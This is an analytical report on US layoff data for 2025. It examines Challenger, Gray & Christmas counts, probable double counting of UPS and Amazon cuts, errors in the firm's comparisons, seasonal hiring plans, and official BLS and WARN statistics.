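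Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) reports a larger example, UPS's new plan to cut 30,000 jobs. The tables for that month list 31,243 cuts in transportation, 31,415 in Georgia and 30,784 attributed to contract loss. Challenger evidently assigned all or nearly all of the UPS cuts to Georgia, the company's home state, and to contract loss.

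### UPS: when did it announce the 48,000 cuts?

UPS (2025), the earnings release of 28 October, reports two separate reductions in its notes on costs. The company had cut its operational workforce by about 34,000 positions in the first nine months of the year, and its Fit to Serve program was meant to eliminate about 14,000 positions, mainly in management. The combined figure of 48,000 does not appear in the company's results.

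News organizations added the two figures, and some counted the total as 2025 cuts. Virginia Business, for instance, reported that UPS had eliminated about 48,000 jobs "this year".

UPS had made nearly all of the operational cuts by the time of the release. It was reducing its deliveries for Amazon, its largest customer, and planned to cut them by more than half between 2024 and June 2026. It had closed daily operations at 93 buildings. Finance chief Brian Dykes said that most of the 34,000 positions were part-time and that UPS had eliminated them largely through attrition and buyouts (Fortune, 2025). UPS had offered buyouts to full-time drivers, and 90% of the people affected had left by 31 August, according to PortCalls' *UPS cuts 34K jobs in 2025, cites driver buyouts* (2025).

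UPS had also announced many of these cuts before. In April it said it would eliminate 20,000 positions during the year and close 73 buildings, according to *UPS Is Laying Off 20,000 Employees and Closing Over 70 Locations* (Shibu, 2025). Bloomberg's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025) described the October figure of 34,000 as a 70 percent increase on the company's previous target. A 70 percent increase on 20,000 is exactly 34,000, so the October figure must include the April plan, and only 14,000 of the operational cuts were new.

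The management cuts began earlier. UPS's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report from November, dates the start of Fit to Serve to 2023. In January 2024, the company announced 12,000 cuts to management positions and contractors worldwide, according to The Columbian (2024). These were almost certainly an earlier stage of the same program.

UPS had spent $463 million on Fit to Serve by the end of September 2025, only $47 million of it that year, and expected to spend about $10 million more. Most of the managers had therefore probably left before 2025 began.

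| Part of the 48,000 | Positions | When UPS announced it | Progress by 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational cuts in the April plan | 20,000 | April 2025 | Made by the end of September |
| Further operational cuts | 14,000 | October 2025 | Made by the end of September |
| Management and contractor cuts in the 2024 plan | 12,000 | January 2024 | Nearly complete |
| Further cuts under Fit to Serve | 2,000 | Between January 2024 and October 2025 | Nearly complete |

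At most, then, 16,000 of the 48,000 cuts were new in October.

### Did Challenger count the April plan again?

Challenger seems to have included UPS's April plan in its April count, among the 22,050 warehousing cuts. Transportation, the other industry where it might have put UPS, had only 1,662 cuts that month.

Georgia's figures support the same conclusion, although the available reports do not give the state's number for April. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025) implies that Georgia's running total was 25,254 at the end of April. The whole South had only 19,476 cuts in the first quarter, and 8,832 of those were in other southern states in January alone. Georgia therefore had no more than about 10,600 cuts before April and at least 14,600 in April. Fortune reported that the 20,000 UPS cuts would fall across the company's entire US network,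 but Challenger's headquarters rule would put them in Georgia.

For October, Challenger may have entered the full figure that John Challenger, the firm's chief executive, mentioned to reporters, or it may have subtracted the cuts it had already counted. The table shows how many cuts some possible entries would leave for other warehousing companies and for other employers in Georgia.

| Possible October entry for UPS | Left for other warehousing employers | Left for other employers in Georgia |
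|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (new operational cuts only) | 33,878 | 32,710 |
| 28,000 (48,000 less the April plan) | 19,878 | 18,710 |
| 34,000 (all operational cuts) | 13,878 | 12,710 |
| 45,000 | 2,878 | 1,710 |

The first three rows would require far more cuts than an ordinary month had. Apart from April and October, warehousing averaged about 2,500 cuts a month in 2025, and no month can have had more than about 7,300. Georgia averaged about 1,300 a month from May to December, excluding October. An entry of roughly 45,000 fits both tables, while an entry of 28,000 would require other warehousing companies and other Georgia employers to have had unusually many cuts in the same month.

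Challenger cannot have included all 48,000 cuts in either its Georgia total or its warehousing total, because both are lower than that. It may have left out some jobs abroad or some closures it had already counted individually. But even if the missing 3,000 or so all came from the April plan, about 17,000 of that plan's cuts would still be counted twice.

Challenger did not lower the April figure to offset the overlap. Its full-year tables still show 105,441 cuts for April and 153,074 for October, so the 2025 total probably includes between 17,000 and 20,000 UPS jobs twice.

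Another 9,000 or more of the October cuts may already have been counted in 2024. Georgia had 15,317 announced cuts in the first five months of 2024 and only 3,273 in the other seven, which suggests that Challenger recorded the plan for 12,000 management and contractor cuts when UPS announced it. Any repeat would add old cuts to the 2025 total and make the increase over 2024 look larger, though it would not be double counting within 2025. The 30,000 cuts that UPS announced in January 2026 do not raise the same problem. Bloomberg's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026) makes clear that they came on top of the 34,000.

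The repeated jobs probably appear under two different reasons as well. The year's restructuring total fell in the May report even though employers announced 14,388 such cuts that month, so Challenger must have removed exactly 20,000 earlier cuts from the category. The same report lists 20,000 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", none announced in May.

Challenger thus appears to have moved one plan for 20,000 cuts from restructuring to Technological Update. The UPS plan matches it in size and date, and UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, had said that automation would "lessen our dependency on labor". But the tables do not name the employer, and another company may have planned the same number of cuts.

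In October, cost-cutting was the only reason with a total large enough to include a single entry of 45,000 cuts. If the 20,000 cuts listed under Technological Update are from UPS, most of them appear again under cost-cutting, and almost all of the Technological Update cuts for 2025 come from one company's plan.

An entry of this size would mean that UPS accounted for about 94 percent of warehousing's October cuts, and the company said it was shrinking mainly because of the loss of Amazon's parcels. Challenger's October release, however, presented the surge in warehousing cuts as a sign of "ongoing overcapacity and automation-driven restructuring" across the industry.

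Andy Challenger stressed in Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* that the cuts across industries were not only in entry-level positions. That may be true of October as a whole, but the largest group of cuts announced that month was mostly part-time jobs for drivers, package handlers and other operational staff.

### Amazon: 14,000 cuts or 30,000?

Amazon's share of the October total is uncertain. The company confirmed that month that it was cutting 14,000 corporate jobs, which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed to excess layers of management and the company's culture. Reuters had reported that the cuts could reach 30,000, but Amazon had not publicly announced that figure, so a strict count of employers' announcements would include only 14,000.

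Challenger may have used the higher Amazon figure. On the day of the October release, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Layoffs rise to recession-like levels through October, new report says* (2025) quoted John Challenger on layoffs of a size not seen since 2020: "48,000 from UPS, potentially 30,000 from Amazon". He chose the higher figure after Amazon had confirmed the lower one, but he was describing layoffs under discussion and did not say which figure his firm had counted.

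The tables allow a rough check. As with UPS, it works by asking how many cuts each possible entry leaves for everyone else.

| | October 2025 | Left if Amazon is 14,000 | Left if Amazon is 30,000 | Monthly average, January–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 33,281 | 19,281 | 3,281 | 11,986 |
| AI as the cited reason | 31,039 | 17,039 | 1,039 | 1,931 |
| Washington state | 40,108 | 26,108 | 10,108 | 4,172 |

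The technology figure is compatible with either entry. Other technology companies would have announced either 19,281 or 3,281 cuts, and both numbers are plausible, since the whole industry announced more than 19,281 in April and fewer than 3,281 in June.

The AI total fits an Amazon entry of 30,000 better than one of 14,000, assuming Challenger attributed all of Amazon's cuts to AI. If the entry were 14,000, other employers would have cited AI for 17,039 cuts in October, almost as many as all employers did in the previous nine months.

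Washington state's total also fits an Amazon entry of 30,000 better than one of 14,000, whichever reason Challenger gave for the cuts. An entry of 14,000 would leave 26,108 cuts for other employers in the state, more than Washington's total for the whole third quarter (20,786). An entry of 30,000 would still leave 10,108, which is unusually high. The whole technology industry had 33,281 cuts, so at least 6,800 of Washington's cuts must have come from other industries or from parts of Amazon that Challenger classified elsewhere.

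Challenger could also have reached the AI figure without the higher number by putting Amazon's 14,000 cuts and UPS's 14,000 management cuts under AI, which would leave a plausible 3,039 for all other employers. But this would not explain Washington's total, and employers other than UPS would then account for more than 16,000 cuts attributed to cost-cutting, a category that had averaged about 3,000 a month.

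Challenger is therefore more likely to have counted 30,000 cuts for Amazon than 14,000. The evidence is weaker than for UPS, where two tables give similar figures.

The difference mattered in January 2026, when Amazon announced 16,000 more cuts. Challenger counted all of them as new, and they made up most of the month's 22,291 technology cuts. The two confirmed rounds of 14,000 and 16,000 total 30,000, the number Reuters had reported in October. If Challenger had already entered 30,000 in October, it counted 46,000 cuts for plans that covered 30,000, and included 16,000 of them in the 2025 total before Amazon announced them. If it had entered 14,000, it counted nothing twice. Challenger did not correct October's total in the January release either, leaving it at 153,074.

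### October without the repeated and unconfirmed cuts

If Challenger entered 45,000 cuts for UPS and 30,000 for Amazon, correcting both entries would lower October's total from 153,074 to about 108,000. This correction counts only the 16,000 UPS cuts that could have been new and the 14,000 that Amazon had confirmed. The lower total is still twice the September figure and 94 percent more than in October 2024.

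Excluding UPS and Amazon, the October total was about 78,000 cuts, 40 percent more than all employers announced in October 2024. The remaining plans averaged about 175 positions each, up from about 135 in September. Other employers were also announcing more and larger cuts, but their increase was far smaller than the 175 percent in the release.

The same corrections would take about 45,000 cuts, or just under 4 percent, off the January–November total of 1,170,821. The increase over the first eleven months of 2024 would shrink from 62 to 56 percent.

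## November and December 2025: the 1.17 million total and its comparison with earlier years

Employers announced 71,321 job cuts in November 2025, 53 percent fewer than in October but 24 percent more than in November 2024. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November Cuts Fall From October; Up 24% From November 2024* (2025), released on 4 December, puts the total for the first eleven months at 1,170,821. November's count was the highest for that month since 2022, when employers announced 76,835 cuts.

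Verizon accounts for nearly all of the increase over November 2024. Telecommunications providers announced 15,139 cuts, up from 51 a year earlier, and Challenger attributed most of them to Verizon. The company planned to cut more than 13,000 jobs, according to IndustryWeek's *November Challenger Report* (2025). Excluding telecommunications, the November count fell slightly, from 57,676 in 2024 to 56,182 in 2025.

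The Verizon plan probably also explains two other large numbers in the November tables. New York, where Verizon is based, had 19,756 cuts, up from an average of about 8,200 a month from January to October. Restructuring was the most common reason for cuts, with 20,217, up from 7,588 in October.

Changes in other industries largely cancelled out. Carmakers and their suppliers announced 2,892 cuts, down from 11,506 in November 2024. Food companies announced 6,708, up from 2,331, and most of that increase came from beef producers. Technology companies announced 12,377, about 2,000 more than a year earlier.

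In December, announced job cuts fell to 35,553, the lowest for any month since July 2024 and 8 percent below December 2024. This brought the 2025 total to 1,206,374, 58 percent more than in 2024 and the seventh-highest annual total since 1989, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026).

The year-end report also describes the fourth quarter's 259,948 cuts as the highest fourth-quarter total since 2008. Without the roughly 45,000 UPS and Amazon cuts in October that were probably repeated or unconfirmed, the total would be about 215,000, lower than the 222,493 in the fourth quarter of 2020.

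### The 54 percent error

The release of 4 December reported a 54 percent increase over 2024. The firm had compared the first eleven months of 2025 with the total for all of 2024, 761,358, which included 38,792 cuts announced in December. Employers announced 722,566 cuts from January to November 2024, so the correct increase is 62 percent.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November 2024 Job Cuts Rise* (2024), published a year earlier, contains the correct figure, as does the industry table in the release that made the error. Only the main comparison was wrong, and the percentages for individual industries and for hiring plans correctly compare eleven-month totals.

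Many news outlets copied the mistake. Fox Business' *US layoffs soar past 1.1M in 2025, highest level since the pandemic* (2025) gave 761,358 as the total for "the first 11 months of 2024". Quartz (2025), Fortune, IndustryWeek and NewsNation's *Layoff announcements top 1.1 million, most since 2020 pandemic* also reported an increase of 54 percent. CME Group (2025) avoided the mistake by comparing the 2025 total with 722,566.

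On 8 January 2026, about a month after the news stories appeared, Challenger published a correction at the end of its report for December. It also changed the web version of the November release, which still carries its original date of 4 December.

The error made 2025 look better than it was and distorted the trend. The firm had correctly reported a 65 percent increase through October, so the increase appeared to drop to 54 percent through November and then rise to 58 percent for the full year. With the correct November figure of 62 percent, the increase narrowed steadily.

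Some outlets made a more serious mistake about what the number meant. Quartz wrote that 1.17 million people "have lost their jobs", but the figure counts announced cuts. Fortune's headline described "corporates" sacking 1.1 million workers, although 308,091 of the announced cuts were in government.

### Two more full-year totals in the wrong place

The same release lists the six years since 1993 in which announced cuts passed 1.1 million by the end of November. Its figure for 2001, however, is the total for the whole year, 1,956,876. PLANSPONSOR's *Challenger* (2002) reported 1,795,292 cuts for the first eleven months of 2001, and CBS News' *Pink Slip Blizzard* (2002) reported 161,584 for that December. These add up to the release's figure.

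Challenger's January correction did not mention this error, and the corrected web version still listed the full-year figure for 2001. Challenger had made the same mistake with 2020 in its October report, and Fox Business' *Layoffs in October hit highest level for month in 22 years* (2025) repeated the wrong figure.

All three mistakes used a full-year total instead of a partial one, and none affects the count for 2025. The ranking also stays the same, as the next table shows. The December figures for years other than 2001 and 2025 are the annual totals minus the eleven-month totals.

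| Year | January–November | December | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,227,725 | 77,030 | 2,304,755 |
| 2001 | 1,795,292 (listed as 1,956,876) | 161,584 | 1,956,876 |
| 2002 | 1,373,906 | 92,917 | 1,466,823 |
| 2009 | 1,242,936 | 45,094 | 1,288,030 |
| 2025 | 1,170,821 | 35,553 | 1,206,374 |
| 2003 | 1,143,406 | 93,020 | 1,236,426 |
| 2008 | No more than 1,100,000 | At least 123,993 | 1,223,993 |

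With the right figure, 2001 is still second and 2025 fifth. The total for 2002 is less certain. PLANSPONSOR reported 1,338,135 cuts through November of that year, 35,771 fewer than Challenger now lists, but 2002 ranks third with either number. PLANSPONSOR's figures for October and November 2002 fit the firm's current quarterly table, so the difference must come from earlier months, perhaps because the firm later corrected those figures.

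The table also shows why 2025 ranked fifth through November but seventh for the full year. Employers announced 93,020 cuts in December 2003 and at least 123,993 in December 2008, which raised both years' totals above 2025's.

Fifth place in the eleven-month ranking was not secure in any case, because removing about 45,000 repeated and unconfirmed UPS and Amazon cuts would leave roughly 1,126,000, which is below 2003. The full-year rank is more secure. With the same cuts removed, 2025 would still be well ahead of the next year down, 2005, which had 1,072,054. Only a much larger change would alter the rank, such as leaving out the 293,753 cuts listed under DOGE Actions, which would put 2025 ninth.

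### What "the highest since 2020" means

The 2025 total was the highest since 2020, as Challenger says, but that compares it with only four other years. Two of those years had the lowest totals since 1990, with employers announcing 321,970 cuts in 2021 and 363,824 in 2022.

From 2010 to 2019, employers announced an average of about 533,000 cuts a year, with a high of 606,082 in 2011. The 2025 total is nearly twice the 2011 figure. Fortune noted that 2020 is the only year since 2009 with more announced cuts than 2025.

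Employers announced far more job cuts in 2020 than in 2025. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2020 Job Cuts Report* (2020), they announced 671,129 in April alone, equal to 57 percent of the total for the first eleven months of 2025. The firm attributed 633,082 of the April cuts to COVID-19. In the second quarter of 2020 employers announced 1,238,364 cuts, more than in all of 2025.

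The pandemic cuts also differed in kind from those of 2025. The firm tracked nearly 2,600 separate announcements in April 2020, up from an average of 252 a month before March. Bars, restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses announced 415,206 cuts in the first four months of that year, almost all because of COVID-19. Andrew Challenger said employers had "every intention" of bringing workers back, though he expected most of the jobs would not return soon. Few of the large plans of 2025 included rehiring. The federal government, UPS, Amazon and Verizon were all trying to operate with fewer people.

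### The annual series and the size of the labor force

The US labor force (people working or looking for work) was about 171 million in 2025, 38 percent larger than in 1989 and 17 percent larger than in 2003. The same number of announced cuts is therefore a smaller share of the labor force than it was twenty years ago. The next table shows Challenger's total for each year divided by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average labor force figure for that year.

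| Year | Announced job cuts | Labor force (millions) | Cuts per 1,000 people in the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 111,285 | 123.9 | 0.90 |
| 2001 | 1,956,876 | 143.7 | 13.61 |
| 2002 | 1,466,823 | 144.9 | 10.13 |
| 2003 | 1,236,426 | 146.5 | 8.44 |
| 2004 | 1,039,735 | 147.4 | 7.05 |
| 2005 | 1,072,054 | 149.3 | 7.18 |
| 2008 | 1,223,993 | 154.3 | 7.93 |
| 2009 | 1,288,030 | 154.1 | 8.36 |
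| 2020 | 2,304,755 | 160.7 | 14.34 |
| 2021 | 321,970 | 161.2 | 2.00 |
| 2022 | 363,824 | 164.3 | 2.21 |
| 2023 | 721,677 | 167.1 | 4.32 |
| 2024 | 761,358 | 168.1 | 4.53 |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 170.8 | 7.06 |

The adjustment moves 2025 from seventh to eighth, just behind 2005. 2004 is nearly tied with 2025, which would have ranked ninth with about 1,500 fewer announced cuts. The Bureau's figure for 2025 is not precise enough to separate 2025 from 2004, because the government shutdown kept the Bureau from collecting October data, so the annual average covers only eleven months. The Bureau also warns that changes in its population estimates affect comparisons over time.

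Using the number of people in work as the denominator breaks the tie and puts 2025 ninth, with 7.38 announced cuts per 1,000, compared with 7.47 in 2004 and 7.56 in 2005. Removing the UPS cuts that Challenger probably counted twice also breaks the tie. But nobody has checked the 2004 and 2005 totals for similar repeats, so it is fairest to rank 2025 level with those two years.

Neither 2004 nor 2005 was a recession year. After the adjustment, 2025 is closer to the mid-2000s, when large companies routinely announced more than a million cuts a year, than to 2001 or 2009. Its rate was still higher than in any year since 2009 except 2020, and more than one and a half times the rate in 2024.

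The ranking also depends on the period compared. Fox News reported 964,232 cuts for January to November 2005 and 930,690 for the same months of 2004. Adjusted for the size of the labor force, 2025 is ahead of both years over those months, with 6.85 cuts per 1,000 people in the labor force against 6.46 in 2005 and 6.31 in 2004. 2005 has the higher rate only in the full-year figures, because employers announced almost 108,000 cuts in December 2005.

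Econofact's fact check *Were announced layoffs in October 2025 the highest for any October* (2025) found that the October total was the highest for that month since 2003, even as a share of the labor force.

The start of the series is a poor baseline for any of these comparisons. Challenger's table lists 9,850 cuts for the first quarter of 1989 and 107,052 for the first quarter of 1990. A jump that large suggests that the early count missed most announcements, though announcements may also have increased. In its April 2020 report, the firm said it began tracking in January 1993, which is presumably why some of its rankings start in that year and others in 1989. The choice of starting year does not affect 2025's rank, since no annual total before 1993 exceeded 555,292.

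### Hiring plans and the missing seasonal jobs

The Challenger report also tracks employers' hiring plans. Through November 2025, employers had announced plans to hire 497,151 workers, 35 percent fewer than the 761,954 a year earlier and the fewest for the period since 2010, when the total was 392,033. Many news stories cited this figure alongside the job cuts as evidence that companies had stopped hiring.

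The 2011 figures support the ranking. According to ForexLive's *2011 Announced Layoffs 606,082 vs 529,973 In 2010*, employers announced 537,572 planned hires in 2011, including 14,074 in December, which leaves 523,498 through November, slightly more than in 2025. A month earlier, Challenger had called the 2025 total the lowest since 2011, but employers added 63,527 planned hires in November 2011 and only 9,074 in November 2025, which put 2025 below 2011. Moeller gives much lower annual totals for 2009 (272,573) and 2008 (118,600).

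Most announced hires are temporary jobs for the winter holidays, and these account for all of the decline in hiring plans between the two years. Seasonal plans fell by 287,630, from 660,150 to 372,520, the lowest since the firm began tracking them in 2012. All other hiring plans rose 22 percent, from 101,804 to 124,631, so the total fell by 264,803.

The seasonal decline comes almost entirely from companies that gave a number in 2024 and little or nothing in 2025.

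| Seasonal hiring plans | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 125,000 | None listed | −125,000 |
| Target | 100,000 | 4,200 | −95,800 |
| Other companies listed only in 2024 | 85,150 | None listed | −85,150 |
| Other companies listed in both years | 350,000 | 351,720 | +1,720 |
| Companies listed only in 2025 | None listed | 16,600 | +16,600 |
| Total | 660,150 | 372,520 | −287,630 |

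UPS and Target account for 77 percent of the drop. Other companies no longer on the list include Macy's, the discount retailer Burlington and the supermarket chain Aldi. Amazon, Spirit Halloween, Bath & Body Works and three other companies gave figures in both years, and their combined plans hardly changed.

Companies that don't publish a seasonal hiring figure may still be hiring. D'Innocenzio (2025), in *Holiday hiring forecast to fall to 16-year low*, reported that UPS, Target and Macy's had declined to give figures, which was "a departure from the past". Target (2025) invited applications for seasonal jobs in all 50 states and also had about 43,000 "On-Demand" employees who could take extra shifts. Challenger's figure of 4,200 is about two people for each of Target's nearly 2,000 stores, so it probably covers only some locations.

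UPS probably did hire fewer people. Its chief executive told investors it expected to deliver fewer parcels a day in the United States than in the previous holiday season, because it was giving up Amazon business. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) also reported that UPS was reducing its reliance on seasonal workers. But a drop from 125,000 to zero is not believable for a company still preparing for a considerable holiday surge.

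If UPS and Target had announced the same numbers as in 2024, total hiring plans through November would have been about 718,000, only 6 percent lower than the year before. That assumption is generous for UPS, but just 26,348 more planned hires, about a fifth of UPS's 2024 figure, would have lifted 2025 above 2011 and overturned the claim about 2010.

Challenger also missed at least one public hiring plan. DICK'S Sporting Goods (2025) announced on 16 October that it would hire about 14,000 seasonal workers, including about 4,750 at Foot Locker, which it had recently bought. Challenger counted the retailer's plan for 8,000 in 2024, but its 2025 table has no entry for the company. Including the missing plan would close more than half of the gap between 2025 and 2011.

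Companies had been withdrawing from the list for several years. Walmart gave a figure of 150,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2022, and has had no entry since. FedEx's last entry was 90,000, in 2021. Kohl's announced 90,000 in 2022, but in 2025 it said only that it was hiring. The missing figures may partly reflect weak hiring, because a company planning a large increase has more reason to publicise it. But Walmart and Target both said they were giving more of the extra work to existing staff, which reduces seasonal hiring without necessarily reducing total hours worked.

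Seasonal hiring announcements follow actual retail hiring only loosely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Seasonal Retail Hiring Report* (2025) lists official figures for the jobs that retailers added in the last three months of each year. In 2023, announcements fell by 4 percent while the number of jobs added rose by 11 percent. In 2024, announcements rose by 15 percent while the number of jobs added fell by 4 percent. The two need not match exactly, because the announcements include delivery companies and the official figures do not.

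In September, the firm forecast that retailers would add fewer than 500,000 jobs in the 2025 holiday season, compared with 543,100 in 2024. A total just under 500,000 would be the smallest holiday increase since 2009, but it would be only about 8 percent below 2024, far less than a 44 percent drop.

A change in classification makes the retail figures look even worse. Challenger counted Amazon's 250,000 seasonal jobs under retail in 2024 and evidently moved them to technology in 2025. As a result, technology hiring plans rose from 14,707 to 258,084, while retail plans fell from 535,960 to 112,705. CME Group reported that retailers' plans for September and October fell from 534,450 to 112,455, the lowest since 2009. If Amazon's jobs are counted under retail in both years, the 2025 figure for those two months is 362,455, and the fall is 32 percent instead of 79 percent.

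### Hiring plans outside the holiday season

Permanent and other non-seasonal hiring plans had already collapsed before 2025. The next table subtracts the seasonal plans from the January–November totals.

| Year | All hiring plans | Seasonal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,662,433 | 967,300 | 695,133 |
| 2022 | 1,430,671 | 597,600 | 833,071 |
| 2023 | 777,101 | 573,300 | 203,801 |
| 2024 | 761,954 | 660,150 | 101,804 |
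| 2025 | 497,151 | 372,520 | 124,631 |

Non-seasonal hiring plans fell by three quarters in 2023 and by half in 2024. Seasonal announcements rose in 2024, which offset much of the second fall in the total. Non-seasonal plans rose slightly in 2025, but the total did not show this because seasonal figures were missing.

That increase was concentrated in a few industries. Entertainment and leisure companies announced 29,274 hires through November, up from 1,400 in the same months of 2024, an increase larger than the entire gain in non-seasonal plans. Insurers announced 13,101, up from 695, while energy companies announced 3,215, down from 12,719.

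Government hiring plans rose from 1,674 to 13,678, but 9,628 of these were rescinded federal layoffs and attempts to rehire dismissed staff. Without them, and without entertainment and leisure, non-seasonal hiring plans were about 14 percent lower than in 2024.

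## What official labour statistics showed about layoffs in 2025

A government shutdown halted the official jobs reports from 1 October to 12 November 2025. When Challenger, Gray & Christmas released its October count on 6 November, the latest official unemployment rate was 4.3 percent, for August. September's figures came out on 20 November, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an October rate because it had not surveyed households that month. While the official reports were halted, investors, journalists and the Federal Reserve had to follow the labor market through private data and state records.

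This gave the Challenger report unusual influence. SoFi's *With Or Without You*, a market commentary from an online finance company, says investors were relying on Challenger and the payroll processor ADP. It says two major stock indices fell between 1 and 2 percent on the day of the October report. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Challenging The Challenger Report*, a note from an investment research firm, also blames the report for the fall, but calls its headline "somewhat sensational".

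### Private and Federal Reserve estimates during the shutdown

ADP estimated that private companies added 42,000 jobs in October after two months of declines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The information industry lost 17,000 jobs, and professional and business services lost 15,000. But Goldman Sachs expected total payrolls to have fallen, according to *Are Layoffs Accelerating?*, a newsletter post by the economist Jared Bernstein.

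State unemployment offices kept processing claims during the government shutdown, so outsiders could estimate the national total. Bloomberg News estimated initial claims at about 218,000 in the week to 25 October, down from 231,000 a week earlier, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. Both numbers are low, although claims by federal workers had jumped. Bernstein expected those claims to fall once the government reopened and brought the workers back.

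In late October, before the Challenger report, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, citing risks to employment. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said that many companies were announcing layoffs or planning little hiring, and that the Fed was watching this "very carefully".

WARN notices were the best support for Challenger's October figure. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collect the notices from state websites and update their totals twice a month. Their preliminary tally for October was 39,006 workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Notices of Impending Layoffs by US Companies Surged in October* (2025). In data going back to 2006, the monthly total had been higher only in 2008, 2009, 2020 and May 2025. The May total was above 40,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh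 Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts*.

That ranking needs some caution. The October total covers 21 states, according to CCE Online News. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2025) explain in *Advance Layoff Notice Data from the WARN Act* that the long-run sum includes only states with continuous data since January 2006, that this group can change with each update, and that the series is not an official product of the Cleveland Fed. The ranking is also not adjusted for workforce growth since 2006, and 39,006 workers equal only about 2 percent of the layoffs and discharges that the Bureau later estimated for October.

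Other analysts saw a milder rise. Bernstein, citing Goldman Sachs's charts of the Challenger and WARN data, described both series as volatile, near their levels in the healthy labor market of the 2010s, and edging up at the end. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025), a research firm, found that WARN filings rose in October, but by less than Challenger's count.

### Layoffs and discharges month by month

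The official estimates did not settle until March 2026. For the preliminary October figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended the adjustment that normally aligns JOLTS with the payroll survey, and it delayed later releases. It also needed a special adjustment for federal employees on deferred resignation, who left the payroll on the last day of a month, after that month's payroll survey. The annual revision in the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) then changed the figure for every month of 2025. The table compares the seasonally adjusted estimates with Challenger's unadjusted counts.

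| Month (2025) | Layoffs and discharges, revised | As previously published | Revised rate | Announced job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,738,000 | 1,674,000 | 1.1% | 49,795 |
| February | 1,867,000 | 1,780,000 | 1.2% | 172,017 |
| March | 1,595,000 | 1,590,000 | 1.0% | 275,240 |
| April | 1,818,000 | 1,789,000 | 1.1% | 105,441 |
| May | 1,671,000 | 1,611,000 | 1.1% | 93,816 |
| June | 1,843,000 | 1,796,000 | 1.2% | 47,999 |
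| July | 1,772,000 | 1,787,000 | 1.1% | 62,075 |
| August | 1,832,000 | 1,725,000 | 1.2% | 85,979 |
| September | 1,816,000 | 1,781,000 | 1.1% | 54,064 |
| October | 1,891,000 | 1,850,000 | 1.2% | 153,074 |
| November | 1,660,000 | 1,701,000 | 1.0% | 71,321 |
| December | 1,666,000 | 1,762,000 | 1.1% | 35,553 |

The revision added 323,000 layoffs and discharges to the 2025 total but lowered the figures for November and December. Layoffs at the end of the year therefore look lower now than they did in early 2026, when the published figures still showed them rising in December.

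Layoffs and discharges were higher in October than in any other month of 2025, but the increase of 75,000 from September was not statistically significant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* gives 234,000 as the smallest significant change between those two months. The October high is therefore only weak support for the Challenger count. The only statistically significant monthly change in 2025 was a fall of 272,000 in March, the month when Challenger's count peaked.

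The state estimates also differ from Challenger's. Georgia and Washington had more than half of the cuts announced in October, but official layoffs rose by only 13,000 in Georgia and 5,000 in Washington, and neither change was significant. The largest increases were in New Jersey and South Carolina, at 20,000 each. The mismatch is unsurprising because Challenger apparently listed most of the UPS and Amazon cuts at the companies' headquarters, and UPS had already made nearly all of its cuts.

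Layoffs fell in the two months after the October announcements, although a quick wave of dismissals should have raised them. The fall does not show that employers dropped their plans, because the survey is too imprecise to detect cuts on this scale. Even if employers had carried out all of October's roughly 108,000 new and confirmed cuts as dismissals in a single month, the increase would have been less than half the smallest change that counts as statistically significant in the survey.

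### Where layoffs rose during the year

Employers laid off or discharged 21,239,000 workers in 2025, 6 percent more than the 20,014,000 in 2024. The total had risen every year since 2021, when it was 17,104,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the average monthly rate as 1.1 percent of employment in both 2024 and 2025, but the unrounded rate rose.

Layoffs in professional and business services, which include temporary staffing agencies, rose by 744,000, about three fifths of the net increase. They rose by 224,000 in arts, entertainment and recreation, and by 160,000 in health care and social assistance. Layoffs in the information industry rose by 13 percent, but only from 395,000 to 447,000.

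Announced job cuts and actual layoffs can diverge widely, as they did in retail. Retailers announced three times as many cuts in the first nine months of 2025 as in the same months of 2024, but official retail layoffs for the full year fell slightly, from 1,998,000 in 2024 to 1,978,000 in 2025. Closing a large chain produces a big announcement, but the industry dismisses about two million people in an ordinary year, and most of those dismissals are never reported in the news.

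Announced cuts cannot explain most of the national increase in layoffs. Challenger counted about 445,000 more cuts in 2025 than in 2024, while official layoffs rose by 1,225,000. Even if every additional announced cut had been a layoff carried out in 2025, these cuts would account for 36 percent of the rise. The actual share must be lower, because the additional cuts include most of the planned federal cuts, which agencies made mainly through resignations and retirements.

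### Payrolls, hiring and unemployment

Payroll employment first appeared to have grown by 584,000 in 2025, which KPMG's *A miserable year for workers* (2026) called the weakest growth since 2020. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered the figure to 181,000 after its annual check of survey estimates against employers' unemployment insurance tax records, according to NACS's *Job Growth Was Overstated in 2025, but 2026 Has Strong Start* (2026). That is about 15,000 jobs a month. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs website Indeed, called 2025 "an exceptionally weak year by almost any standard" in the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*.

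The 2025 figure may change again. The Bureau has since estimated that the next annual revision will lower employment by another 79,000, according to AskFuzz's *US job growth revised down 79,000 in preliminary estimate*.

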